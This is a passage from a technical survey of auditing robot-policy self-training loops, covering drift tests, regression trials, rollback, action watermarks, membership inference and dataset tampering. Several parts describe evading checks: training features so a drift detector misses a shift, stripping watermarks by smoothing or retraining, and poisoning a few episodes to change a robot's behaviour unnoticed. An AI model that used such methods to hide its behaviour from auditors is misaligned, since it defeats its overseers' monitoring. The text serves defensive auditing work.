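The data may have changed even if no alarm was raised. Suppose the measured shift is 0.02 standard deviations with 500 episodes per set. A 90% interval runs from −0.08 to 0.12, which rules out a shift of 0.15 but not one of 0.10. In an *equivalence test*, which formalises this reasoning, the auditor first chooses the largest acceptable difference, then tests the null hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops such tests with MMD and related distances.

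### How a comparison can mislead

Treating frames as independent samples can cause a test to flag a tiny difference between datasets as drift. Suppose 500 episodes contain 300 frames each, and any two frames in an episode have a correlation of 0.5. The 150,000 frames then carry about as much information about the average as 1,000 independent ones. A test that ignored the correlation would raise a false alarm 87% of the time.

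*Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* takes a fixed number of frames from each rollout, which also stops long episodes from dominating. With six frames and the same correlation, the false alarm rate would still be 29%. Shuffling whole episodes in the permutation test solves this. In the classifier test, all frames from an episode must go on the same side of the train/test split, or the classifier can score well by recognising episodes it has already seen. Episodes may also depend on each other, as they did on the day the oven mitt wore out. In that case, the auditor should shuffle entire recording sessions.

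#### Rare tasks and similar totals

Comparing whole datasets can miss a large change in a rare task. Suppose 10 of the 500 episodes in each dataset involve fragile boxes, and the grip force on those boxes rises by 1.5 standard deviations. The average over all episodes rises by 0.03 standard deviations, which a test would detect 8% of the time. Comparing only the ten fragile-box episodes in each dataset would detect the change roughly 90% of the time.

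Rabanser and colleagues found a similar weakness when they removed some or all of the images in one of ten categories. Their best method detected the change in 7% of tests with 100 images and 40% of tests with 1,000.

The overall distribution of actions can also stay the same while the distribution in each situation changes. Suppose half the boxes arrive on the left and half on the right, and operators grip boxes in either place from the near or far side equally often. The policy always grips left-hand boxes from the near side and right-hand boxes from the far side. The operators' data and the policy's rollouts both contain equal numbers of near and far grips, so the divergence between them is zero. Computed separately for each position, the divergence is 0.31, because the policy uses only one grip there.

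An auditor can look for changes in behavior between cycles by comparing the actions recorded in matched states. Another option is to run the policies from each cycle on the same stored images and compare their commands. This holds the situations fixed, but it can miss new behavior in states those images don't cover, such as states the demonstrations never reached.

#### Features and baselines that change

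Many auditors will use a policy's own image features, since raw images are hard to compare. If they use each new policy's features, the measured distance can change even when the images don't. For this reason, *BEACON* recalculates its distances during training. Dividing by the typical distance between neighbours cancels uniform stretching of the features, but it doesn't help if the new policy has stopped representing an object's colour.

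*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) shows that such a loss can hide a change completely. In an imitation-learning example, the demonstrations come from environments that gradually change, and a sequential detector quickly flags the change in both the raw images and the features of an ordinary policy. The researchers then train a policy whose features the detector does not flag. This is useful for a robot that should ignore colour, but an auditor who relied on those features would miss the shift.

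*VANE* uses one fixed policy, so the scale doesn't change between cycles as long as the auditor processes old and new images with the same version of that policy. A fixed set of features can still leave out something important, so it helps to repeat the comparison with another set. Grislain and colleagues, for example, used raw pixels and two separate pretrained image models to measure how closely the robot reached its planned images.

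A frozen baseline can also become obsolete. If a customer switches from boxes to bags, every later comparison will raise an alarm, and further drift will be hard to distinguish from the change of task. The developers can record new demonstrations with bags as a second baseline and keep the old one for any remaining boxes. Updating the baseline automatically with recent rollouts would stop the alarms, but it would also hide the drift that the baseline was meant to detect.

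### From an alarm to a cause

An alarm means that the sets differ, and good data can differ from demonstrations too. If the robot learns to turn a fallen box upright, a classifier will easily pick out those rollouts because no operator demonstrated the recovery. *VANE* similarly notes that MMD on images does not measure what the actions mean or how hard the task is for the robot.

Rabanser and colleagues found two harmless changes in standard image collections. Their tests detected a difference between the official training and test sets of a collection of handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right. They also divided a collection of object photographs by angle, with one range in the first set and the remaining angles in the second. The tests detected this difference too, but the change in angle did not reduce the accuracy of the network that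 recognised the objects.

To estimate whether a change was harmful, they took the images that a classifier most confidently assigned to the new set, obtained correct labels and checked the original network's accuracy on them. They needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the sample to get a good estimate. For a robot, an operator could review the most distinctive rollouts for useful recoveries, bad habits or mistakes by the success detector. This would be harder than labelling digits, since a clumsy action may not cause harm until much later in the episode.

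Splitting the data helps locate the cause. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates changes in the starting state, the physics, the reward and the way software runs the policy, among others. Its experiments change one of these at a time in a small grid world, for example by making obstacles move or rounding the policy's outputs. A deployed robot may undergo several changes at once, but its recordings can narrow down the possibilities:

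| Where the difference appears | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Starting states of all attempts | Deliveries, resets or people around the robot |
| Starting states of accepted rollouts only | The success filter |
| The policy's actions in similar states, but not the operators' | The policy or its run-time settings |
| Both the policy's and the operators' actions in similar states | New objects, new instructions or a hardware fault |
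| The arm's movement after the same command | Motors, joints or a heavier load |

The second row requires the rejected rollouts, and the third and fourth require a label for who controlled each frame. The operators' recent actions serve as a control group, because the operators handle the same boxes with the same worn gripper but don't inherit the policy's habits. But operators usually take over in difficult situations, so the auditor should compare their corrections with earlier corrections from similar states.

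Splitting each dataset by task phase shows at which point in the task the robot's behaviour changed. In the square-nut task, for example, Mirchandani and colleagues could have compared across cycles the robot's actions just before the nut reached the peg. If those actions had stayed the same while the grasp changed, a poor grip would have been the more likely cause of the decline.

Each split of the data adds tests. Five phases, four starting regions and two sources of control make 40 comparisons, and at the 5% level about two of them would show a significant difference even if nothing had changed. An auditor can search for suspicious groups in half the episodes and then test only those groups in the other half, correcting for the number of groups tested.

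## Testing the retrained policy

Comparing datasets can show that a robot's recorded actions near the peg have changed, but not whether the next policy will get the nut onto the peg. To find out, developers need *closed-loop trials*, in which the policy controls the robot and its actions affect what it must respond to next. Trials on a real robot are slow and usually require someone to reset the scene, so developers may be inclined to measure prediction error on held-out demonstrations instead.

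Prediction error on demonstrations can't distinguish the two versions of the policy in the earlier example, where an arm pushes a box 1 mm to the left at each step. Both versions issue the same commands in every state the operators visited, so their errors are identical, even though one stayed within 5 mm of the path and the other ended about 48 mm away.

### Good predictions from policies that fail

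Kripner and Straka compared prediction error with success in their simulated chess task, running policies trained only on demonstrations through the same 1,000 trials. When they trained on 100 demonstrations, the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out demonstrations came after about 2,000 updates and never succeeded at the task. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled, but the success rate had risen to 10%.

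The distance between predicted and recorded actions was also a poor guide to the success rate. After about 79,000 updates, the distance was 22–24 mm for all five dataset sizes, from 100 to 10,000 demonstrations, while the success rate ranged from 8% to 48%.

Lowering the learning rate at the end of training also raised the success rate. With 10,000 demonstrations and 165,000 updates, the policy succeeded 49% of the time when the learning rate stayed constant and 60% when it fell to zero over the last tenth of training. Developers who stop training before this final stage in one cycle and after it in the next could mistake the difference for an effect of the new data. These gaps may differ in size for other tasks or robots.

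In a more extreme case, Jia (2026), in *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*, cut a public robot policy, Octo-Base, from 12 layers to 8 and trained the smaller version to imitate the original. On 600 held-out trajectories, the small policy was 99.6% as accurate as the original at predicting gripper commands and equally good at predicting the direction of movement. But in simulated attempts to put an eggplant in a basket, the original succeeded in 40 of 72 and the small policy in none.

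Compression caused this failure, not repeated retraining, so the case isn't evidence that self-training loops collapse. But it shows that a policy can pass its developers' usual offline checks and still fail every trial. A retrained policy could do the same, because those checks would again use states from trajectories that the policy didn't generate.

Jia examined 24 of the trials in detail. The small policy moved the eggplant in 18 and grasped it in 11, compared with 20 for each action with the original policy, but it never got the eggplant to the basket. Further training that included demonstrations from a related dataset brought some of its action statistics closer to the original's, including how often it closed the gripper, but its success rate stayed at zero. An auditor who compared only overall action distributions would have seen an improvement.

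Replacing half of the training data with successful rollouts of the original policy, recorded in the test environment, raised the small policy's success rate to 18 of 36 trials. The original policy succeeded in 17 of 36, and a control trained without the rollouts stayed near zero. Jia suspects that the small policy had lacked examples from the states it reached, but the rollouts differed from the other data in other ways too, and the experiment didn't show which difference caused the improvement.

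### A regression test for each cycle

Programmers use *regression tests* to check that a new version of their software can still do what earlier versions could. For the box-packing arm, a test could use these fixed starting states:

- 100 from ordinary work
- 25 for each rare layout, such as boxes against a wall
- 25 for each older task that the robot still has to do

The developers run the new policy, the previous one and the first one from every starting state, mixing the order so that all three are tested under the same conditions. They rerun the first policy rather than rely on its stored score because the gripper may have worn since that score was recorded. If the first policy now scores lower too, the robot or its surroundings have probably changed.

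The rules for counting trials should also stay fixed. Kripner and Straka gave every policy the same 25 chess moves on their real arm. A person reset the king and recorded the furthest stage the robot reached. They never discarded a failed trial, and repeated one only if the set-up was wrong, such as when the king started on the wrong square.

The test should include older tasks because training on new data can erase the policy's ability to do them. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on five real single-arm tasks, one after another. A policy trained only on the first task scored 100 out of 100 on it, and one trained only on the second scored 97.5. After training on all five in turn, the policy scored 20 on the first task and 0 on the second. Mixing in stored demonstrations of earlier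 tasks kept those scores at 100 and 95.

*Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports that, across ten tasks trained in sequence in simulation, success fell by an average of 76.8 percentage points from its peak. That average includes the last task, which the policy had no time to forget.

Others have found much less forgetting, as the title of *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) suggests. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when a VLA learned tasks in sequence. This required reinforcement learning, a large pretrained model and LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Removing any of the three brought the forgetting back. Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated benchmarks understate forgetting because their tasks are similar and may already appear in the pretraining data.

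Developers also need several training runs with different random seeds to tell whether a cycle's data helped. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train policies for a simulated two-arm task. Three runs of the same method with different seeds had best success rates of 23%, 70% and 73%. A single run can be enough to decide whether to install the policy it produced, but a lucky seed can make a harmful dataset look useful.

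### What an average can hide

In the earlier example of two packing strategies, ten cycles of full replacement raised success from 75% to 89% for boxes in the open and cut it from 30% to 1% for boxes against a wall. If a third of the test boxes stand against a wall, the first and last policies both average 60%. If only 5% do, the average rises from 73% to 85%, even though the robot can now hardly pack boxes against a wall.

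Testing rare layouts as a separate group requires fewer trials than random sampling. About 25 trials per policy are enough to detect a fall from 30% to 1%, but a random sample with 5% wall boxes would need about 500 trials to include 25 with wall boxes.

Even separate success rates may not reveal a lost strategy if the remaining one works in every tested layout. Developers can record which approach the robot uses in each trial, or block the usual one. If a policy always reaches for mugs from the left, placing an obstacle there will show whether it can still reach from the right.

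Averages over tasks have the same weakness. In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) started with a VLA that could attempt ten simulated household tasks. For the five tasks it did worst on, they collected expert demonstrations that began where the policy seemed to need help. They then fine-tuned the policy on different mixtures of data and ran 50 trials per task.

| Training data | Five weak tasks | Five other tasks | All ten |
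|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.0% | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| New demonstrations only | 0.4% | 56.4% | 28.4% |
| New, plus old data for the weak tasks | 42.8% | 83.6% | 63.2% |
| New, plus all old data | 49.2% | 95.6% | 72.4% |

In the third row, the overall average rose while success on the other five tasks fell 4 points. Chance could explain a fall that small, even with 250 trials per figure. Success on single tasks varied far more. In another of their runs, which also kept all the old data, one task had 45 successes in 50 trials, then none, then 37 at three successive tests during training.

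### How many trials it takes

To compare success rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% level with 80% power, each policy needs roughly

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent trials. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 680 trials per policy, or 23 hours of robot time at two minutes each. A fall to 80% takes about 200, and a fall to 70% about 60. *Physical AI* gives a similar figure for distinguishing 60% from 70%, about 356 trials per policy.

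With 25 trials per policy, a test can reliably detect a fall from a 90% success rate only if the new rate is below about 60%. The chance of detecting a fall to 85% is about 8%, barely above the 5% false alarm rate. Kripner and Straka therefore interpret only large differences between their real-arm policies. Even a perfect score of 20 successes in 20 trials is compatible with a true success rate as low as 83%, according to *Physical AI*.

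Ruling out a drop in success rate, as in an equivalence test, also takes many trials. If both policies have a true success rate of 90%, developers need about 450 trials per policy to show that the new one is at most 5 percentage points worse, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

Testing both policies from the same starting states can reduce the number of attempts needed. Developers can then use *McNemar's test*, which counts only the pairs of attempts where one policy succeeds and the other fails. Suppose only the old policy succeeds in 7% of pairs, and only the new one succeeds in 2%. Success again falls from 90% to 85%, but about 280 pairs are enough to detect the drop. Pairing doesn't reduce the number of attempts if the two policies' failures are unrelated. Adding new starting states is better than repeating attempts from the same few, since *SIME* found that repeated attempts usually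 end the same way.

Developers can also stop testing early when the result is clear. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduces a sequential test that runs more trials for harder comparisons, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends it to graded scores. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a difference that took 80 trials to establish with success-or-failure scores and 18 with a continuous score. But graded scores can reward progress that never leads to success. Jia's small policy, for example, would have earned credit for 11 grasps even though it delivered no eggplants. Developers therefore still need to report completions separately.

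### Gates and rollback

Developers can use a *gate* to keep a policy that tests poorly from being installed, or *rollback* to restore the previous policy if the new one performs badly in use. Qin and colleagues tested both on the two-arm task. They created the bad versions by adding random noise to the policies' parameters, so the experiment shows how well the two mechanisms catch deliberately damaged policies, but not how much skill retraining destroys.

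The gate ran the current and candidate versions for 30 new episodes each and accepted the candidate if its average reward was no more than 10% below the current version's. It rejected all 12 damaged versions, but this was almost guaranteed, because the damage had lowered each one's reward by at least 16%. The gate also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged candidates. Some of those may really have been worse, since ordinary training can also lower performance.

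The rollback system installed every candidate and restored the previous version if reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three iterations. It caught 9 of the 12 damaged versions. The three it missed all came from one training run, where the measured drops in reward were within the 15% limit.

Both rules can miss slow decline because their reference points move. If each new policy earned 5% less reward than the last, the gate would accept every one. The rollback rule would never trigger, because reward would always be just under 10% below its median. After ten cycles, 40% of the original reward would be gone. Comparing each candidate with the first policy would reveal the loss by the third cycle, even with a 10% tolerance, given enough trials to measure it accurately.

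Restoring an old policy may not restore its old performance, because the robot or its surroundings may have changed since then. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) added disturbances such as sensor noise and delayed motors after installing new versions in simulation, and rollback succeeded in about 80% of cases. In a self-training loop, the withdrawn policy's rollouts also remain in the data pool unless someone removes them. Developers can find them through lineage links like those RoboLineage uses in its release decisions, then exclude them or review them again before the next cycle.

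### Keeping test episodes out of training

Recordings of evaluation trials can be useful training data, but a developer who trains on them can no longer treat the same starting states as an independent test. Ai and colleagues used evaluation episodes to train π0.7, and Kripner and Straka contributed theirs to Oopsie Data, an open collection of robot rollouts.

If successful trials from a fixed test go into the next training mixture, the new policy trains on working solutions to the test's exact layouts. Its test score can then rise even if it does no better on other layouts.

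Jia repaired the policy using 324 rollouts from 12 layouts and ran the final test on 12 others. Changing only the random seed would have repeated the same scenes, because in that simulator the seed affected only the policy's choice of actions and the layout number alone determined the scene. The repaired policy succeeded in 24 of 36 trials on the repair layouts and 18 of 36 on the new ones, compared with 19 and 17 for the original policy. The repaired policy's larger gap between layouts is small enough to be chance, but it is in the direction one would expect if the policy had partly specialised in the layouts it trained on.

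Test results can also influence a policy through the choice of checkpoint, without entering its training data. Karli and Fitzgerald tested 20 checkpoints from their best run and reported the one with the highest overall success, 72.4%. The last checkpoint scored 69.4%. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be partly luck, so the chosen checkpoint needs a fresh test. Jia avoided this problem by choosing a checkpoint on the recorded layouts before testing on the new ones. Jia then reported that checkpoint's 18 successes, even though a later checkpoint got 21.

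A retraining loop repeats this kind of choice in every cycle, so even a test set that never enters training gradually becomes less independent. Developers can hold back a second set of starting states and use it only occasionally. To train on a failure found in testing, they can move its starting state to the training set and replace it with a new one of the same kind. They then have to run the first policy from the new state too, so they need to have kept that policy's checkpoint and the software to run it.

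## Recognising policy-generated episodes when records are missing

Developers can calculate a human share or choose a frozen baseline only if they know which episodes people controlled. Suppose the developers of the box-packing arm buy 10,000 episodes recorded by several companies. The files contain images, joint readings and commands, but no record of whether a person or a policy was in control. The developers might ask whether a policy produced a given episode, which policy it was, or whether a particular model was trained on it. These questions need different methods, because recognising an episode as a rollout doesn't identify the policy that produced it or show whether anyone used it for training.

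### Did a policy produce the episode?

The most direct approach is to train a classifier on episodes whose source is known, using features of the motion such as speed, pauses, straightness of the path and jitter in the commands. These features probably help somewhat in telling policy episodes from human ones, since the policies in earlier experiments moved more uniformly than people.

Judging single episodes is much harder than comparing datasets. In the grasp-angle example, the first policy's angles have 0.9 times the standard deviation of the operators'. With about 700 episodes from each source, an auditor has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the best possible classifier, given one grasp angle at a time, is right only 53% of the time, because most angles are common in both sources. It is right 73% of the time for rollouts from the tenth cycle of full replacement. Combining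 several features should help if they don't all measure the same thing.

*X-Diffusion* (2025) trains a classifier for a related problem, telling people's own movements from a robot's. The classifier receives the current state and a short sequence of actions with random noise added, and estimates the probability that the actions came from a robot. The human dataset was much larger, so the researchers sampled equally from both to keep the classifier from favouring the "human" label. They then measured how much noise each human sequence needed before the classifier gave it at least a 50% chance of being robotic. Teleoperated demonstrations and rollouts both show a robot moving, so an auditor would have to train a new classifier on episodes labelled by whether a person or the policy was in control.

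Research on cars gives some idea of the accuracy to expect. In *Are you a robot?* (2024), a classifier distinguished autonomous vehicles from human-driven ones with about 80% accuracy from video clips, and about 93% when information about the vehicle's state was added. Joint readings, which robot datasets usually contain alongside video, should help in the same way, but driving is too different from handling objects to expect the same figures.

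Even 93% accuracy leaves many wrong labels when rollouts are rare. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 purchased episodes are rollouts and the classifier is right 93% of the time for both sources. It flags 930 rollouts and 630 demonstrations, so 40% of the flagged episodes are false alarms. The auditor can still estimate the overall share of rollouts by correcting for the known error rates:

(share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (0.156 − 0.07) / (0.93 − 0.07) = 10%

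The correction fails if the error rates change. If the classifier is right only 80% of the time on a new robot, it flags 2,600 episodes, and the same formula estimates that the policy generated 22% of the episodes, when the true figure is 10%.

A new robot could easily cause such a change. A heavier arm may smooth out the jitter that distinguished human operators from policies, and a different teleoperation device may change where operators pause. The classifier may also have learned an irrelevant difference, such as the lighting in the one laboratory that supplied all the rollouts. To check for this, the auditor should test the classifier on robots, laboratories and policies absent from its training data.

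As behaviour-cloned policies improve, their episodes become harder to classify, because the policies are trained to act like their operators. *Autonomous Human-Robot Interaction via Operator Imitation* (2025) tested this resemblance with a two-legged robot designed for social interaction. Participants interacted with the robot for 30 seconds in each setting and guessed whether a trained operator or the model was controlling it. The operator pretended to steer even when the model was in control. Participants mistook the model for the operator 46% of the time and the operator for the model 45% of the time, so they did little better than guessing. The visible evidence can therefore be weak, though a classifier with access to the joint readings might detect differences that people miss.

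### Which policy produced it?

A policy's owner can make its rollouts easier to recognise by adding a *watermark*, a hidden pattern in the robot's actions that the owner can find with a secret key. This requires planning, because the owner can't add a watermark to motion already recorded.

#### Coloured noise in the robot's movements

Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025), in *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, designed a watermark that an auditor can detect from outside the robot, for example with a video camera. It works with policies that choose actions partly at random:

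a = μ(o) + Σ(o) · ε

Here μ(o) is the average action for observation o, Σ(o) sets how far the policy strays from it, and ε is fresh random noise at each step. The watermark replaces ε with noise that only the key holder can reproduce:

1. The owner chooses a key, which consists of a random seed and a frequency band.
2. Software generates noise from the seed, filters it to keep mainly frequencies in the band, and rescales it to the usual variance. The result is called *coloured noise*.
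3. The robot adds this noise to its actions in place of ε.
4. An auditor with the key regenerates the noise and stretches it in time to match the recording. The policy's exact control rate may be unknown, so the auditor tries a range of rates.
5. For each rate, the auditor measures how closely the noise matches the robot's movement within the band, and keeps the highest score.

The score uses *coherency*, which works like a correlation at a single frequency and has a magnitude between 0 and 1. If the robot's body responds to commands in a linear way that doesn't change over time, that response doesn't lower the coherency, so an auditor can look for a watermark in the motor commands using only the robot's velocity. Other movement and sensor noise do lower the coherency. If r is the ratio of the watermark's power to all other power at a given frequency, the squared magnitude of the coherency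 is r/(1 + r). This is 0.5 when the two powers are equal and 0.09 when the watermark has a tenth of the other power.

At any single step, the marked noise has the same distribution as ordinary noise, but it is correlated across successive steps, which can affect performance. In a simulated pendulum-balancing task, one frequency band interfered with the policy, and the researchers had to switch to lower frequencies. With suitable bands, the marked and unmarked policies earned similar rewards.

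In a physical test, wheeled robots drove to random targets while a motion-capture system tracked them. Each of the 40 repetitions lasted 50 seconds, or about 1,000 policy decisions. The coloured noise was among the easiest watermarks to detect, and in simulated tasks detection was nearly perfect, even from rendered video. The researchers checked for false attributions by running the detector with the wrong key. A rival method based on several sine waves was just as easy to detect, but it often appeared to match the wrong key as well, which coloured noise did not.

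Detection levelled off at around 1,000 steps in most tasks, and many manipulation episodes are shorter than that. An auditor might have to combine several episodes from the same policy, which is difficult when the source of each episode is unknown. The method also doesn't work for policies that always choose the same action in the same situation. In a self-training loop, the mark may weaken as action spread shrinks, because its strength depends on Σ.

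#### A keyed start for each group of actions

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, hide the pattern earlier in the process. Many recent policies generate a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, by starting from random noise z and refining it. In a marked chunk, the owner mixes this noise with a reference r:

z′ = √(1 − β²) · z + β · r

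A random-number generator produces r from the secret key, an episode identifier and the chunk's position in the episode. The key also determines which chunks carry the mark. Both z and r follow a standard normal distribution, so z′ does too, whatever the mixing strength β. In the main experiments β was 1, so r completely replaced z in up to five chunks per episode.

To check an episode, the owner uses software to search for starting noise that would make their model produce the recorded commands, penalising implausibly large noise values. The software then measures how well the recovered noise matches r and compares the result with the scores for 32 decoy keys. Adding up the scores from several episodes strengthens the evidence.

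The owner therefore needs the model, the key, the episode identifier, the commands that reached the robot, and the images and instruction that the policy received. The owner does not need the suspect system's internal noise or every output of its model. In one test, the owner saw only 7 of the model's 32 output channels.

Liu and colleagues tested π0.5 and LingBot-VA, a *world-action model*, which predicts how the scene will change and then chooses actions. Both policies controlled simulated robots with one or two arms. The table gives the *AUC*, the chance that a marked episode scores higher than an unmarked one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows how often the correct key scored highest among 33 keys.

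| Policy and robot | Task success without → with mark | AUC, one episode | Marked policies detected, 16 episodes | Correct key, one episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA, one arm | 94% → 96% | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| LingBot-VA, two arms | 57% → 53% | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| π0.5, one arm | 96% → 96% | 0.90 | 100% | 44% |
| π0.5, two arms | 50% → 57% | 0.85 | 100% | 23% |

The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of decoy keys would pass. On rollouts with no watermark, the false alarm rate was at most 1% in three of the four cases and 2.4% in the other, LingBot-VA with two arms. Task success rose in some cases and fell in others, with no consistent sign of harm.

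The results for 16 episodes are less useful for a pooled dataset, because the auditor may have to judge each episode separately. Under Liu and colleagues' formula for detection rates, an AUC of 0.90 corresponds to detecting about 30% of single episodes at a 1% false alarm rate, and an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to detecting about 20%.

Processing the commands can also weaken a watermark. Strong smoothing or added jitter reduced detection of the one-armed π0.5 policy to below 20%, even with 64 episodes, while the policy still succeeded about 95% of the time. Liu and colleagues argue that marks confined to a frequency band are even easier to remove. They added a sine-wave mark directly to the actions and filtered out its band, which cut single-episode detection from 82% to 17% for π0.5. Amir and colleagues point out that such a filter also removes useful movement. The sine-wave mark was simpler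 than the coloured noise Amir and colleagues use, so the experiment doesn't show how easily someone could remove that noise.

#### Stored episodes and retrained policies

In both sets of experiments, the researchers ran a policy and looked for its mark in the resulting movements or commands. They did not look for it in a pooled training dataset. Software that merges datasets may renumber the episodes, but Liu and colleagues' reference noise depends on the original identifier. Trimming the start of an episode shifts the chunks, and the detector searches only for delays of a few control steps. If the dataset stores measured joint movements instead of commands, the auditor must also account for how the motors responded.

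A missing watermark doesn't show that a person controlled the robot, because the rollout may come from an unwatermarked policy. The auditor also needs help from every owner whose policy might have contributed, since each has a different key.

Retraining removes the newer watermark. Liu and colleagues used a marked policy to generate new actions for the images in a set of demonstrations, then trained a second policy on the result. When the second policy ran without the key, detection was at chance, with an AUC of 0.504 for π0.5 and 0.508 for LingBot-VA. The reference noise changes with every episode and chunk, so there is no consistent pattern for the second policy to learn.

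A less hidden version, in which the robot's current state selected one of 20 to 160 fixed patterns, did survive because similar situations produced similar distortions. Policies trained on these actions had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.87. However, the noise distribution no longer matched the ordinary one exactly, and there were far fewer possible keys. Amir and colleagues discuss training a new policy on marked actions as a way to remove their watermark, but did not test it.

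In a self-training loop, the hidden mark can therefore identify the rollouts of policy 1 but not those of policy 2, which was trained on policy 1's rollouts. Developers would have to give each new policy its own key. Even then, the mark would show only which policy produced an episode, and developers would need the lineage record to trace that policy's ancestors.

Some watermarks never appear in ordinary rollouts. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes one that the owner adds by fine-tuning the model on images that contain hidden messages, and that can be detected only through a special check of the model. This may help an owner prove that someone copied a policy, but it can't identify that policy's episodes in a dataset.

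### Did a particular model train on it?

*Membership inference* estimates whether a model was trained on a particular example. Models tend to reproduce their training data more accurately than other data, so an auditor can give a robot policy the example's recorded image and instruction and measure how far the policy's action is from the recorded one. A small error suggests that the example was in the training data.

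In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) split four simulated LIBERO datasets in half, fine-tuned VLAs on one half and kept the other as unseen examples. They used action error to classify single time steps as seen or unseen in training, and got an average AUC of 0.92 for OpenVLA and 0.97 for π0-fast. At a 1% false alarm rate, this method identified about 70% of OpenVLA's training steps.

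Whole episodes give more evidence. The table shows the average AUC for four methods. All of them use the original images and instruction.

| Evidence of training | Also requires | OpenVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability for the recorded actions | Recorded actions and the model's probabilities | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| High confidence in its own actions | The model's probabilities | 1.00 | 0.87 |
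| Small action error | Recorded actions | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Smooth sequence of generated actions | Nothing else | 1.00 | 0.61 |

Someone who can only query the model can therefore learn a lot about its training data. Smoothness is an unreliable signal, however, because it worked almost perfectly for OpenVLA but little better than chance for π0-fast.

Peng and colleagues tested 100 episodes from each half, too few to measure very low false alarm rates. Even with no false alarms among 100 unseen episodes, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. At that rate, an auditor checking 10,000 episodes that were not in a model's training data would wrongly identify about 300 as part of it.

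The models had also seen their training examples many times. OpenVLA trained on around 200 episodes per dataset for at least 25,000 updates. In one of these runs, the AUC for single steps rose from 0.50 before fine-tuning to 0.80 after 1,000 updates and 0.91 after 3,000. Peng and colleagues did not test data from large-scale pretraining. Language models usually see each pretraining example only a few times, and it is much harder to infer which examples they were trained on.

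Self-training may cause another kind of error, because a policy is likely to predict its own actions well. Its rollouts could therefore look like training data even if it was never trained on them. The unseen episodes in these experiments were demonstrations, so the measured error rates don't cover this case.

#### Why membership does not give the human share

Membership inference works only on episodes the auditor already has. Suppose an auditor holds 1,000 public human demonstrations and correctly finds that a model trained on all of them. The test would give the same result if the model had trained on nothing else, making its training data 100% human, or if its developers had also used 9,000 private rollouts of the same length and weight, making it 10% human.

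A positive membership inference result also doesn't show the sampling weights or whether a person or a policy controlled the robot, since training data can include both demonstrations and rollouts. To calculate the human share, the auditor would need a complete list of the training episodes, the source of each frame and the sampling weights, and with all three would not need membership inference.

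#### Which episodes affected performance?

*Influence functions* estimate, without retraining the model, how it would change if its developers removed a training example or gave it more weight. *CUPID* (2025) applies them to robot policies, using evaluation rollouts to estimate how much each demonstration raises or lowers the policy's expected total reward. Developers can then remove demonstrations that seem harmful or choose the most useful episodes from a new batch. *CUPID* reports that this method identified the data behind good performance in simulation and on physical robots.

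Influence scores can't replace source labels, because a clumsy demonstration may lower success while a rollout with a useful recovery raises it. The scores also depend on the situations in the evaluation. In the example of two packing strategies, testing only with boxes in the open would make episodes of strategy B look harmful, and removing those episodes would leave the robot unable to pack boxes against a wall. If the evaluation also included boxes against a wall, the scores could reflect the value of the B episodes.

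### Deliberate tampering

The discussion so far has treated missing labels as accidental, but a contributor may also alter episodes on purpose. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) found that a few tampered episodes could change a robot's behaviour while its success at the ordinary task held steady. They tested only one task, one model and one robot, and did not establish how few tampered episodes an auditor could detect.

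Dataset averages can miss a few tampered episodes, just as they can miss a change in a rare task. If five of 1,000 episodes have been altered, a reviewer who watches 100 at random has a 59% chance of seeing none of them. Ordinary closed-loop trials can also miss the tampering, because a policy trained on those episodes may behave normally in every situation the trials include.

Developers therefore need to authenticate the source of each contribution before training on it. For teleoperated robots, *Continuous Operator Authentication for Teleoperated Systems Using Hidden Markov Models* (2020) proposes recognising operators by how they move. This method is meant to avoid the delay that encrypting and verifying commands can add during live control. But movement is weaker evidence in a training dataset, because a policy trained on an operator's demonstrations may learn that person's style.

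Stored episodes don't have to meet the same time limits, so contributors can digitally sign each one. Unlike a hash alone, a signature shows that someone with a particular private key approved the file. If the recording computer signs each episode when the recording ends, developers can check which registered machine it came from and whether anyone altered it afterwards.

A valid signature doesn't make the contents trustworthy, since a registered contributor can be dishonest or lose control of the key. Developers can limit the effect of bad data by capping how much of the training mixture comes from any one source. If they later find tampering in a source's episodes, they can remove all episodes from that source and retrain the affected policies.
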